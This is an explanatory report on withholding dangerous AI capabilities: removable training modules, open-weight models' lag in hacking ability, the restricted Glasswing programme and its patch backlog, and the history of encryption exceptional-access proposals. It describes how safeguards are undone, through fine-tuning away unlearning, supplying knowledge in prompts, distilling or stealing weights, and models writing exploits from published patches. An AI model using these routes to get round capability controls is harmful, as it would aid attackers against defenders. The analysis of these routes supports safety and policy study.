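where *h*<sub>in</sub> is what the layer receives, *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the module for field *i*, and *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a permitted module and 0 for any other. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run. A company could even set *m*<sub>*i*</sub> to a value between 0 and 1, which restores the skill gradually and leaves general performance unchanged.

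### The compute ratio

To find out how much skill remains, Roland and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text from each field. The loss is lower when the predictions are better. They convert it into a compute ratio by asking how long an ordinary model, trained on all the data, would have to train to reach the same loss:

compute ratio = *L*<sup>−1</sup>(loss of the tested model) / *L*<sup>−1</sup>(final loss of the ordinary model).

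*L*<sup>−1</sup> turns a loss into the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach it. Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology papers falls to 2.1 after 6,000 steps and to 2.0 after 10,000, when training ends. If a model with its virology module switched off has a loss of 2.1, its compute ratio for virology is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for general text and permitted fields, and 0 for fields that are not permitted.

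In this example, a model with a ratio of 0.6 has a loss only 5% higher than the ordinary model's, so the ratio does not mean that the model has lost 40% of its skill. Ratios stay well above 0 because every virology paper contains a lot of ordinary English, which the core can predict.

### What the experiments found

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on a very small model trained on two million children's stories, with four story topics in removable modules. The table shows the compute ratios. The last column gives the ratio after the researchers fine-tuned the model on the removed topics.

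| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model with add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did almost exactly as well as separate filtered models, while fine-tuning reversed nearly all of the unlearning. In one example, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. The boy finds a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters is on, and tiny robots when it is off. The model had lost the topic, but it could still write something quite similar using what it knew about related ones.

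In the next experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on real text. The data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web pages, program code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's performance was again close to that of separate filtered models on general text, permitted fields and removed fields. With the virology module on, its compute ratio for virology was about 0.98.

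Training the separate models took five runs, one on general text alone and one for each of the four fields. GRAM took one run, which saved four-fifths of the computing power. The saving grows with the number of versions a company offers, and would be half for a company that wanted only a public version and a complete one.

A simpler method, which trains a filtered model first and then a small add-on for each field, did about as well in this experiment. But the add-ons interfered with one another, and performance generally fell when more than one was active. GRAM's modules worked together without loss of performance, which matters for a user who needs both virology and cybersecurity.

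GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when the researchers withheld half of the labels, this time with models of 400 million parameters. The compute ratio for the removed fields, where lower means better removal, was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering has to treat unlabelled text as harmless, so the model learns from every dangerous document without a label. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text and updates everything. The researchers think a module that already specialises in virology then absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers, but they haven't tested this directly.

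No developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly, so this result may matter more in practice than the saving in computing power. But the result only covers missing labels. A real classifier also assigns wrong labels, and it would make most of its mistakes on borderline texts, where good and bad uses are hardest to tell apart.

The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the lower the compute ratio for removed fields, while general performance held up. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn how language works, which any text can teach them, while larger models also learn a field's specialized content, which other text doesn't provide. They did only one training run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so chance may have affected those results.

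Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the test was easier for them to pass because the simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens per field. That was about 22% of the smallest model's original training text on the subject and about 0.2% of the largest model's. The attackers in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues had nearly 600 times as much text, and nobody appears to have tested GRAM against an attack of that size.

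### What removable modules leave unsolved

Trusted access requires separating legitimate uses from malicious ones, but GRAM separates only subjects. Switching off a cybersecurity module would affect people who repair software as well as people who attack it. A developer could put repair in the core and exploits in the module, but the core would still learn from ordinary code much of what it needs to write exploits. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method of this kind can separate skills that overlap heavily. They also measured only how well the models predict text, not whether a model without its cybersecurity module would fail to write an exploit.

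The effect of later training is equally uncertain, because Roland and colleagues didn't test whether the separation survives it. Companies use this training, which includes large amounts of reinforcement learning on programming, to turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Moonshot's model became much better at hacking during this phase, so a core trained to solve difficult programming problems might also develop the skills that the module was supposed to contain.

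Someone could also paste the missing knowledge into the prompt, as with a filtered model. Roland and colleagues did not study that attack. All the modules belong to the same model, so a thief who stole the complete weights would get them all.

Even so, a removable module would be a useful backup for filters like those around Claude Fable 5. With the module off, only the core would answer a request that the filters missed. The simulated attacker's small budget matters less for a hosted model like this than for an open-weight release, where the developer would delete the modules before publishing the rest of the model.

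Some companies already filter the training data of models they release. OpenAI filtered the data for an open-weight model in 2025, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to a company document that Fortune (2025) quotes. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but that none had explained precisely what it removed or how well it worked.

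No company is publicly known to use gradient routing or removable modules in a deployed model. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, knows GRAM well, since two of the eleven researchers behind it work there and the company helped provide computing power for the largest experiments. Roland and colleagues warn that using GRAM in a commercial model would take considerable effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

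## How long does withholding a capability help?

Controls on one company's model do little good once malicious users can get the same capability elsewhere. They may use a rival company's model with weaker filters, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A competitor can also use false accounts to distil the stronger model, and a thief can copy its weights.

Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can withdraw them or monitor how people use them. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one is therefore a rough measure of how long withholding a capability can help.

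### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The research organisation Epoch AI, which uses a different index and averages over time, estimated in May that the lag had averaged four months since January.

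The lag is longer in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

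| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, in its own tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, on combined benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test also affects the result. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may understate the lag. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had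 narrowed.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. A measure of how long trusted access helps should start earlier, when vetted users get the model. Members of Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview two months before the public got Fable 5.

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, which limits what the US government can do about them. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure.

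### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Freely available models had not yet caught up with the best closed models at hacking, although *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued later that month that they had. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. British and American government testers placed Kimi K3, which followed in July, above GLM-5.2 but still well below the leading models, according to Aspen Digital.

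Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym in August, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym tests whether models can trigger known flaws from a description, and the best models were already close to its maximum score, so a small lead means little. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored below both American models. Z.ai still considered it dangerous enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

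Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that the forecast was right. Despite its filtered training, it matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Its weights came out 148 days after Mythos 5 launched and 211 days after Glasswing began. At least for this kind of attack, then, one open-weight developer reached the forecast capability about five months after the forecast, slightly sooner than Anthropic expected. It is less clear whether "many" companies have done so.

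Vetted users have since received Mythos 5.2, so they may be ahead again. But if Mythos 5 was dangerous in June, an open-weight model that can do the same things is dangerous to anyone whose defences haven't improved since then.

### Stolen weights

Anyone who stole a model's weights would get its capabilities without the lag. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels by the attackers they should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic hackers, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and encrypting the weights even while the model runs.

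When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. That is closest to RAND's security level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended roughly level 2 for models that could greatly help hackers. A determined state might well steal a model protected to these standards. It would probably keep the model to itself, though, so the theft could end the head start over that state while criminals still had to wait for an open-weight model.

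### How good was the withheld model?

The value of a head start depends on what the restricted model can do that public ones can't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about exploiting flaws than about finding them.

For exploits, the review combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

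No comparable benchmark existed for finding flaws, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had publicly recorded. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, so the organisations may have found more flaws simply because they searched more.

The most direct evidence against a big jump comes from curl, a data-transfer program whose code people and AI tools had already checked many times. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. But Palo Alto Networks, a security company that used Mythos alongside two other models, still saw false alarms in about 30% of cases, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like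 models still requires human intervention* (2026).

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* takes the opposite view, that the model's most significant advance is in finding unknown flaws. Anthropic's later tests fit Epoch AI's view better, because Mythos 5.1 was no better than the public Opus 5 at making programs crash but much better at taking control of them.

If Epoch AI is right, the restriction mainly withheld capabilities that attackers needed, and defenders outside the programme could still use public models to look for flaws. The Glasswing members' results would then be due less to Mythos than to the money and attention that came with it.

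### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing grew from about 50 partners in April to about 200 in June. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them in its own systems.

The partners have published no total for how many of these flaws they have fixed, but a few have published their own results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

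More is known about Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in many cases without outside review | 5,087 |
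| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. In May, when they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most maintainers were still within the usual 90-day repair window. After seven months, that window is a much weaker explanation for the low share of patched flaws.

The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found even fewer repairs, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside its totals. The ledger is probably out of date, because Anthropic's total had risen from 421 to 629 since September, while the ledger's had risen by only 15. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noted that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk.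 But outsiders can't check Anthropic's total of 629 without the details. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

Even by the higher figure, maintainers patched 208 flaws in roughly two months, or about 3.5 a day. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 reported flaws would take about three and a half years, many times longer than any estimate of the lag. Some of those reports will never need a patch, because they are duplicates or don't describe security flaws. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports on those grounds.

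The main bottleneck is the people who have to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Exaggerated warnings make this work harder. Garrity found that, among the flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Having staff who can make repairs seems to matter more for clearing the backlog than having the restricted model.

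### Is a head start worth it?

Anthropic defends its Glasswing programme as "a window of time" in which defenders could repair flaws before attackers got similar models (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). A small programme can protect many people if it includes organisations that many people depend on. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on a typical partner in the second group could affect more than 100 million people. Organisations outside the programme can also benefit from its findings. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that large US banks passed findings on to smaller ones that had no access. Anthropic at first required partners to keep findings inside the programme, but relaxed that rule before the expansion.

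Mozilla, the most optimistic partner, wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Its own record supports this for an organisation that has a security team, controls its code and can send updates straight to its users, but the record of the open-source scan does not support it for volunteers.

Critics object that most defenders got nothing. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that the government and Anthropic kept Mythos from defenders just as attackers gained a nearly as capable open-weight model. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and two hundred partners are at most about one in a thousand of those. The objection became somewhat weaker in August, when Anthropic let business customers run scans with Mythos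 5, and in October, when individuals could apply for Mythos models, but much of the window had passed by then.

Another objection is that repairs help attackers. A published patch reveals where the old version was weak, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. From 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built complete attacks that gave full control of the system. Epoch AI then got similar results with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from patches that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

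Leaving the flaws unrepaired would be worse, since attackers with a capable model could find many of them without the hint. But because of that hint, a head start protects only people who have received the repair. A cloud company can update its own servers at once, but other repairs have to reach many separate devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let attackers imitate a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the library, but those devices still need the update. The software developer jyn, who thinks open-weight models are ending the head start, calls deploying the fixes "the hard remaining part".

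Keeping the details of a flaw secret can temporarily protect users who are slow to update. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, but released some early this time because other developers urgently needed to learn from them. Anthropic also plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter period will pressure maintainers to act quickly, but they are already struggling with the number of reports.

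Restrictions may also push legitimate users towards models without safeguards. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because of such restrictions, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. No one has counted how many defenders have switched because of refusals, and lower prices are another reason to switch. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

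Once an open-weight model has the same capability, withholding it inconveniences honest users and hardly hinders attackers. Anthropic has already dropped its restriction on searching source code for flaws. It still blocks exploit writing, even though anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which writes exploits well.

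## What did exceptional-access proposals promise, and why did security analysts reject them?

Encryption uses a key, a long secret number, to turn readable data into gibberish. Anyone who wants to reverse the process without the key has to guess it. An 80-bit key, the length the US government chose for telephones in 1993, has 2<sup>80</sup> possible values. A computer that tried a trillion of them a second would need about 38,000 years to try them all. Police who tap an encrypted call therefore record only noise. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message can't read it either. Police and intelligence agencies have asked for exceptional access because encryption keeps them from reading evidence that a court has allowed them to collect.

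### The case for a way in

The British government argues that a warrant should work online as it does elsewhere. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different." The spokesperson adds that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions.

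Opponents reply that a warrant lets police search but has never guaranteed that they will find something readable. Suspects could always burn letters or talk in a field. But few people could hide all their communications that way, whereas a phone now encrypts all of its owner's messages automatically.

It is hard to say how often encryption stops an investigation. The European Commission's *Lawful access to data* (2025) estimates that around 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, but much of that evidence is unencrypted or stored on devices that police can open. The FBI used to say it could not open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in one year. In 2018 it admitted that it had miscounted, and The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even 1,000 locked devices could hold evidence of many serious crimes.

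### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed a chip, known as Clipper, that would encrypt telephone calls and still let police listen with a warrant. Its cipher had nearly 17 million times as many possible keys as the American standard of the time. It worked as follows:

1. The factory gave each chip a serial number and a permanent secret key of its own, called the unit key.
2. Two escrow agents, the standards agency NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, each kept one component of the unit key.
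3. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key, which the chips used to encrypt the conversation.
4. Each chip also sent an access field. This contained the session key, encrypted with the unit key, together with the serial number and a checksum, a short number that let the receiving chip check that the field was genuine. The chip encrypted the whole field with a family key that was the same in all chips.
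5. Police with a warrant recorded the call, used the family key to read the serial number, and sent it to both agents with proof of their legal authority.
6. The two components together gave the unit key, which unlocked the session key, which unlocked the call.

The components combined according to the formula

*K*<sub>unit</sub> = *K*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *K*<sub>2</sub>.

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the first agent's component began with 0110 and the second agent's with 1100, the unit key began with 1010. Neither agent could learn anything about the key from its own component, because some value of the other component would produce any given key.

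An agent who wanted to abuse the system therefore needed the other agent's help. But the unit key never changed, so once police had it, they could decrypt every call they had recorded from that telephone. Only rules and supervision could stop them from decrypting calls the warrant did not cover. Blaze points out in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that recovering a call with the government's key was simple however strong the cipher was.

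Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the check on the Clipper chip's access field was too weak to stop users from keeping the encryption while defeating the escrow. NIST replied that Clipper had met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications while still letting police carry out lawful wiretaps. It added that most Americans' telephone calls had minimal protection at the time, and that private use of the chip was voluntary.

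Blaze's finding meant that the people police most wanted to wiretap could use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access, which makes NIST's claim of success hard to accept. The flaw he found did not expose honest users to eavesdroppers. Police targets could also have bought other encryption, since the chip was voluntary. Foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government kept, and few Americans wanted one either. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

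### The analysts' objections

The Clinton administration next promoted key recovery, in which companies or other third parties would hold the keys for encryption software. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, eleven cryptographers and security specialists (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) asked what any such system would have to do to satisfy the government. It would have to cover nearly all encrypted data and deliver keys within hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge.

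All eleven joined four others to write *Keys under doormats* in 2015, after phone makers had begun to encrypt their customers' data by default. The later report therefore updates the earlier one but doesn't independently confirm it. Together, the reports make four main objections, some of which can be established more firmly than others.

Giving police access to past messages would remove a protection called forward secrecy. Modern messaging systems frequently create new keys and delete old ones after use, so someone who steals a device's long-term keys today still can't decrypt messages they recorded last year. If police are to decrypt those messages, somebody must have kept either the old keys or a master key that unlocks them, and a thief who stole either could decrypt the messages too. This objection is close to a proof because it follows from the definition of forward secrecy. It doesn't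 apply to a system that gives police access only to future messages, and it doesn't show how likely a theft is.

Key recovery would have made systems more complex by adding many features, each of which could interact with others in ways that create flaws. The 1997 report noted that the United States alone had more than 17,000 police agencies. Any of them might ask for a key, and each key holder would have to distinguish genuine requests from forged ones. Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997) quotes Blaze, one of the eleven, as calling such systems "extraordinarily hard" to design, build and operate safely. This engineering judgement has some support from Clipper, a single-purpose chip that had a weak check in the part that mattered most to police, even though the National Security Agency helped design it. Blaze's claim does not mean a safe system is impossible,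 and a design that survived years of outside testing would be evidence against his judgement.

A collection of keys that opens millions of people's messages is worth far more to a thief than any one person's key. Under this design, anyone who steals the collection can read everything it covers. The theft itself is a prediction, but attackers have since broken into some of the access systems that governments did require.

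Dividing the keys reduces this risk. If each of two holders had an independent 1% chance per year of losing its components, the chance that both would lose them in the same year would be 0.01%. But the holders may use the same software or employ the same contractor, and then their risks are not independent. Every lawful request also brings the components together, so an intruder in a police computer may not need to break into either holder's computers.

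**Conflicts between countries.** In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson and colleagues ask whether a British developer whose messaging app is used in China would have to give the Chinese police access. A company that builds a way in for one government will find it harder to tell another that it has none. The developer could refuse and leave China, or comply and put dissidents at risk. The dispute over Apple's encryption has since partly confirmed this political prediction by setting two close allies against each other.

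| Objection | Kind of claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping keys destroys forward secrecy | Close to a proof | Limiting access to future messages |
| Complexity creates flaws | Engineering judgement | A complete design that survives long outside testing |
| Stores of keys attract successful attacks | Prediction, although the damage from a theft follows from the design | Dividing the keys among truly independent holders |
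| Governments make conflicting demands | Prediction, partly confirmed | An agreement on which governments get access to whose data |

The preface to the 1998 edition of *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* states that nobody had seriously challenged the report's main finding in the year since it was first published. A year is a short time, and the claim comes from the report itself.

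In their 2015 report, Abelson and colleagues recall that officials in the 1990s had predicted that investigators would "go dark" without guaranteed access. The government dropped its demands, and investigators found ways to collect far more data than before. This history did not refute the official argument for access, because location records and contact lists help solve many crimes but are a poor substitute when a case depends on what two people wrote to each other.

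### New designs in 2018

In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed a design that needed no store of keys. A messaging company normally tells each phone which keys to use for the people in a conversation. If served with a warrant, the company would silently add an investigator as an extra participant. The suspect's phone would encrypt every new message for the investigator as well as the intended recipient. Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines.

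Their proposal answered some of the older objections by leaving the encryption intact and earlier messages unreadable. Levy and Robinson also accepted that governments can't expect access in every case, and they wanted an open debate. Martin recalls that they argued the details of any such scheme would probably become public anyway and that criminals would not simply switch to other services.

In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, published an open letter against the design. They objected that the apps would have to hide the extra participant, either by suppressing the usual notifications or by changing how users verify whom they are talking to. This would weaken users' only means of detecting an intruder, even though the design avoided a master key. A company can't know in advance who will become the subject of a warrant, so the change would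 have to be in everyone's app. A hacker or dishonest employee who gained control of the company's list of keys could then eavesdrop in the same way.

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, presented a design for locked phones in 2018. It uses a pair of keys, a public one that can only encrypt and a private one that can decrypt. The phone encrypts its own passcode with the maker's public key and stores the result:

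stored code = *E*<sub>public</sub>(passcode).

Police who had a warrant and the phone would copy the stored code and send it to the maker. The maker would decrypt it with the private key, kept in a heavily guarded vault. Unlocking a phone this way would also freeze it permanently, so police could not alter the evidence and the owner would notice that someone had accessed the phone.

This design rules out remote mass surveillance, because an attacker needs each phone as well as the private key. Ozzie also argued that phone makers already protect a comparable secret, the keys they use to sign software updates. Critics, several of whom had co-written *Keys under doormats*, replied that a maker needs its signing keys only occasionally and can limit them to a few employees. It would need the unlocking key every day, for requests from police forces all over the world. The more people and machines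 handle a key, the more opportunities others have to steal or misuse it. This is the complexity objection again, and it remains a judgement about how well companies can protect a key in daily use, since nobody has tried Ozzie's design at that scale.

### Scanning on the user's device

Another approach is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device looks for forbidden material before encrypting a message or after decrypting it. In August 2021 Apple announced plans to check photos this way when users uploaded them to its cloud storage. The software would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse and report an account only after enough matches. Supporters argue that such systems protect privacy because almost nothing leaves an innocent person's device.

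That October, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that device scanning can fail, that criminals can evade it, and that governments can abuse it. Most of the 1997 group helped write it. The argument about abuse is the strongest, because a fingerprint reveals little about the picture behind it. If a government added the fingerprint of a banned political cartoon to the list, the same software could look for the cartoon, and the user could not tell. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

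Scanning is also a poor match for a house search, because it examines everyone's property to find suspects, while a warrant lets police search the property of a suspect it names. The comparison would hold if a judge chose whose phone to scan, but scanning could then no longer find offenders nobody suspects yet, which is the main benefit its supporters want.

Experts also disagree about accuracy. In a December 2026 open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures*, 594 scientists from 34 countries say that all widely used fingerprinting methods are less precise and less secure than their developers claimed. They say that attackers can evade the methods and use them to frame innocent people. They do not expect error rates below a few percent for detecting images not yet in any database, or for detecting grooming, in which adults approach children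 online to abuse them. At an error rate of 1%, a service that carried 100 million harmless pictures a day would wrongly flag a million of them.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, takes the opposite view on detecting known images. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), it considers the matching technology effective, compatible with privacy and already established. The two sides are partly considering different risks, since a method can find many known images in ordinary traffic and still fail against someone who tries to fool it.

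### Attempts at a middle way

Some experts wanted to judge each proposal separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole idea. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, convened a committee with members from both sides. Its 2018 report, *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, makes no recommendation for or against access. It lists eight questions for policymakers to ask about any proposal, covering how well it would work at the scale police need, how it would affect security, privacy and trade, what it would cost, how it would fit with existing law and other countries' policies, and who would supervise it.

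These questions make it harder for either side to rely on slogans. A government has to specify what it wants before anyone can answer them, and an opponent has to explain which users a particular design would endanger. But the committee did not say how much loss of security would be acceptable for a given amount of evidence, which is what the two sides disagree about most.

In 2019, a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Princeton University suggested setting aside messages in transit, where it saw no promising approach, and discussing only locked phones that police had already seized. Its conditions included that access to one phone must not help anyone open another, that police must have legal authorisation, and that outsiders must be able to audit the system. The group's members included Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, and Susan Landau, who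 co-wrote *Keys under doormats*.

The group did not endorse any design, and its first condition is difficult to meet. Ozzie's private key could open every phone made to work with it, although only one at a time and only with the phone present. Whether that makes it a master key depends on how much one thinks the need for physical possession limits its use. It would be only a minor limit for a border agency that handles thousands of travellers' phones.

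The group's focus on phones also reflects where readable data still exists. *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025), a German survey of police options, explains that end-to-end encrypted messages are readable only on the devices at either end. Police can therefore install surveillance software on a suspect's device instead of weakening everyone's encryption. German law allows this, but police need a flaw in the device to install the software. This gives them a reason to keep the flaw secret, even though criminals may be using it too.

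### The British order to Apple

Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage, keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple can't read their data even under a court order. In early 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the setting for British users that February. The notice's contents are still secret, but Martin considers the withdrawal Apple's way of complying.

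The government's spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped British police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." That is a fair description for ordinary iCloud accounts, for which Apple holds the keys, but Apple had no such ability for people who had chosen the stricter setting. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), British users have lost a protection against hackers as well as the police, while users elsewhere could still switch it on in late November 2026.

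The order also led to the kind of conflict between countries that Abelson and colleagues had predicted. According to a judgment by Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two other claimants have had their own case before the tribunal since 2025.

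For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed, arguing that confirmation would harm national security. The tribunal rejected this argument on 19 November 2026. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

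### The European Union's plans

The EU is considering access to encrypted data in two projects. In the first, the European Commission (2025) promised to present a technology roadmap in 2026 that would identify ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully "while safeguarding cybersecurity and fundamental rights." An expert group that includes specialists in encryption and fundamental rights is supposed to help. The blog Inside Privacy notes that the Commission has not signalled a law requiring companies to break their encryption. eucrim's *Commission Roadmap on Access to Data for Law Enforcement Purposes* reports that the Commission will also fund research into new decryption tools. Such tools could help police open seized devices without needing a built-in means of access, but the roadmap's main aim depends on there being a safe form of access, which the analysts dispute.

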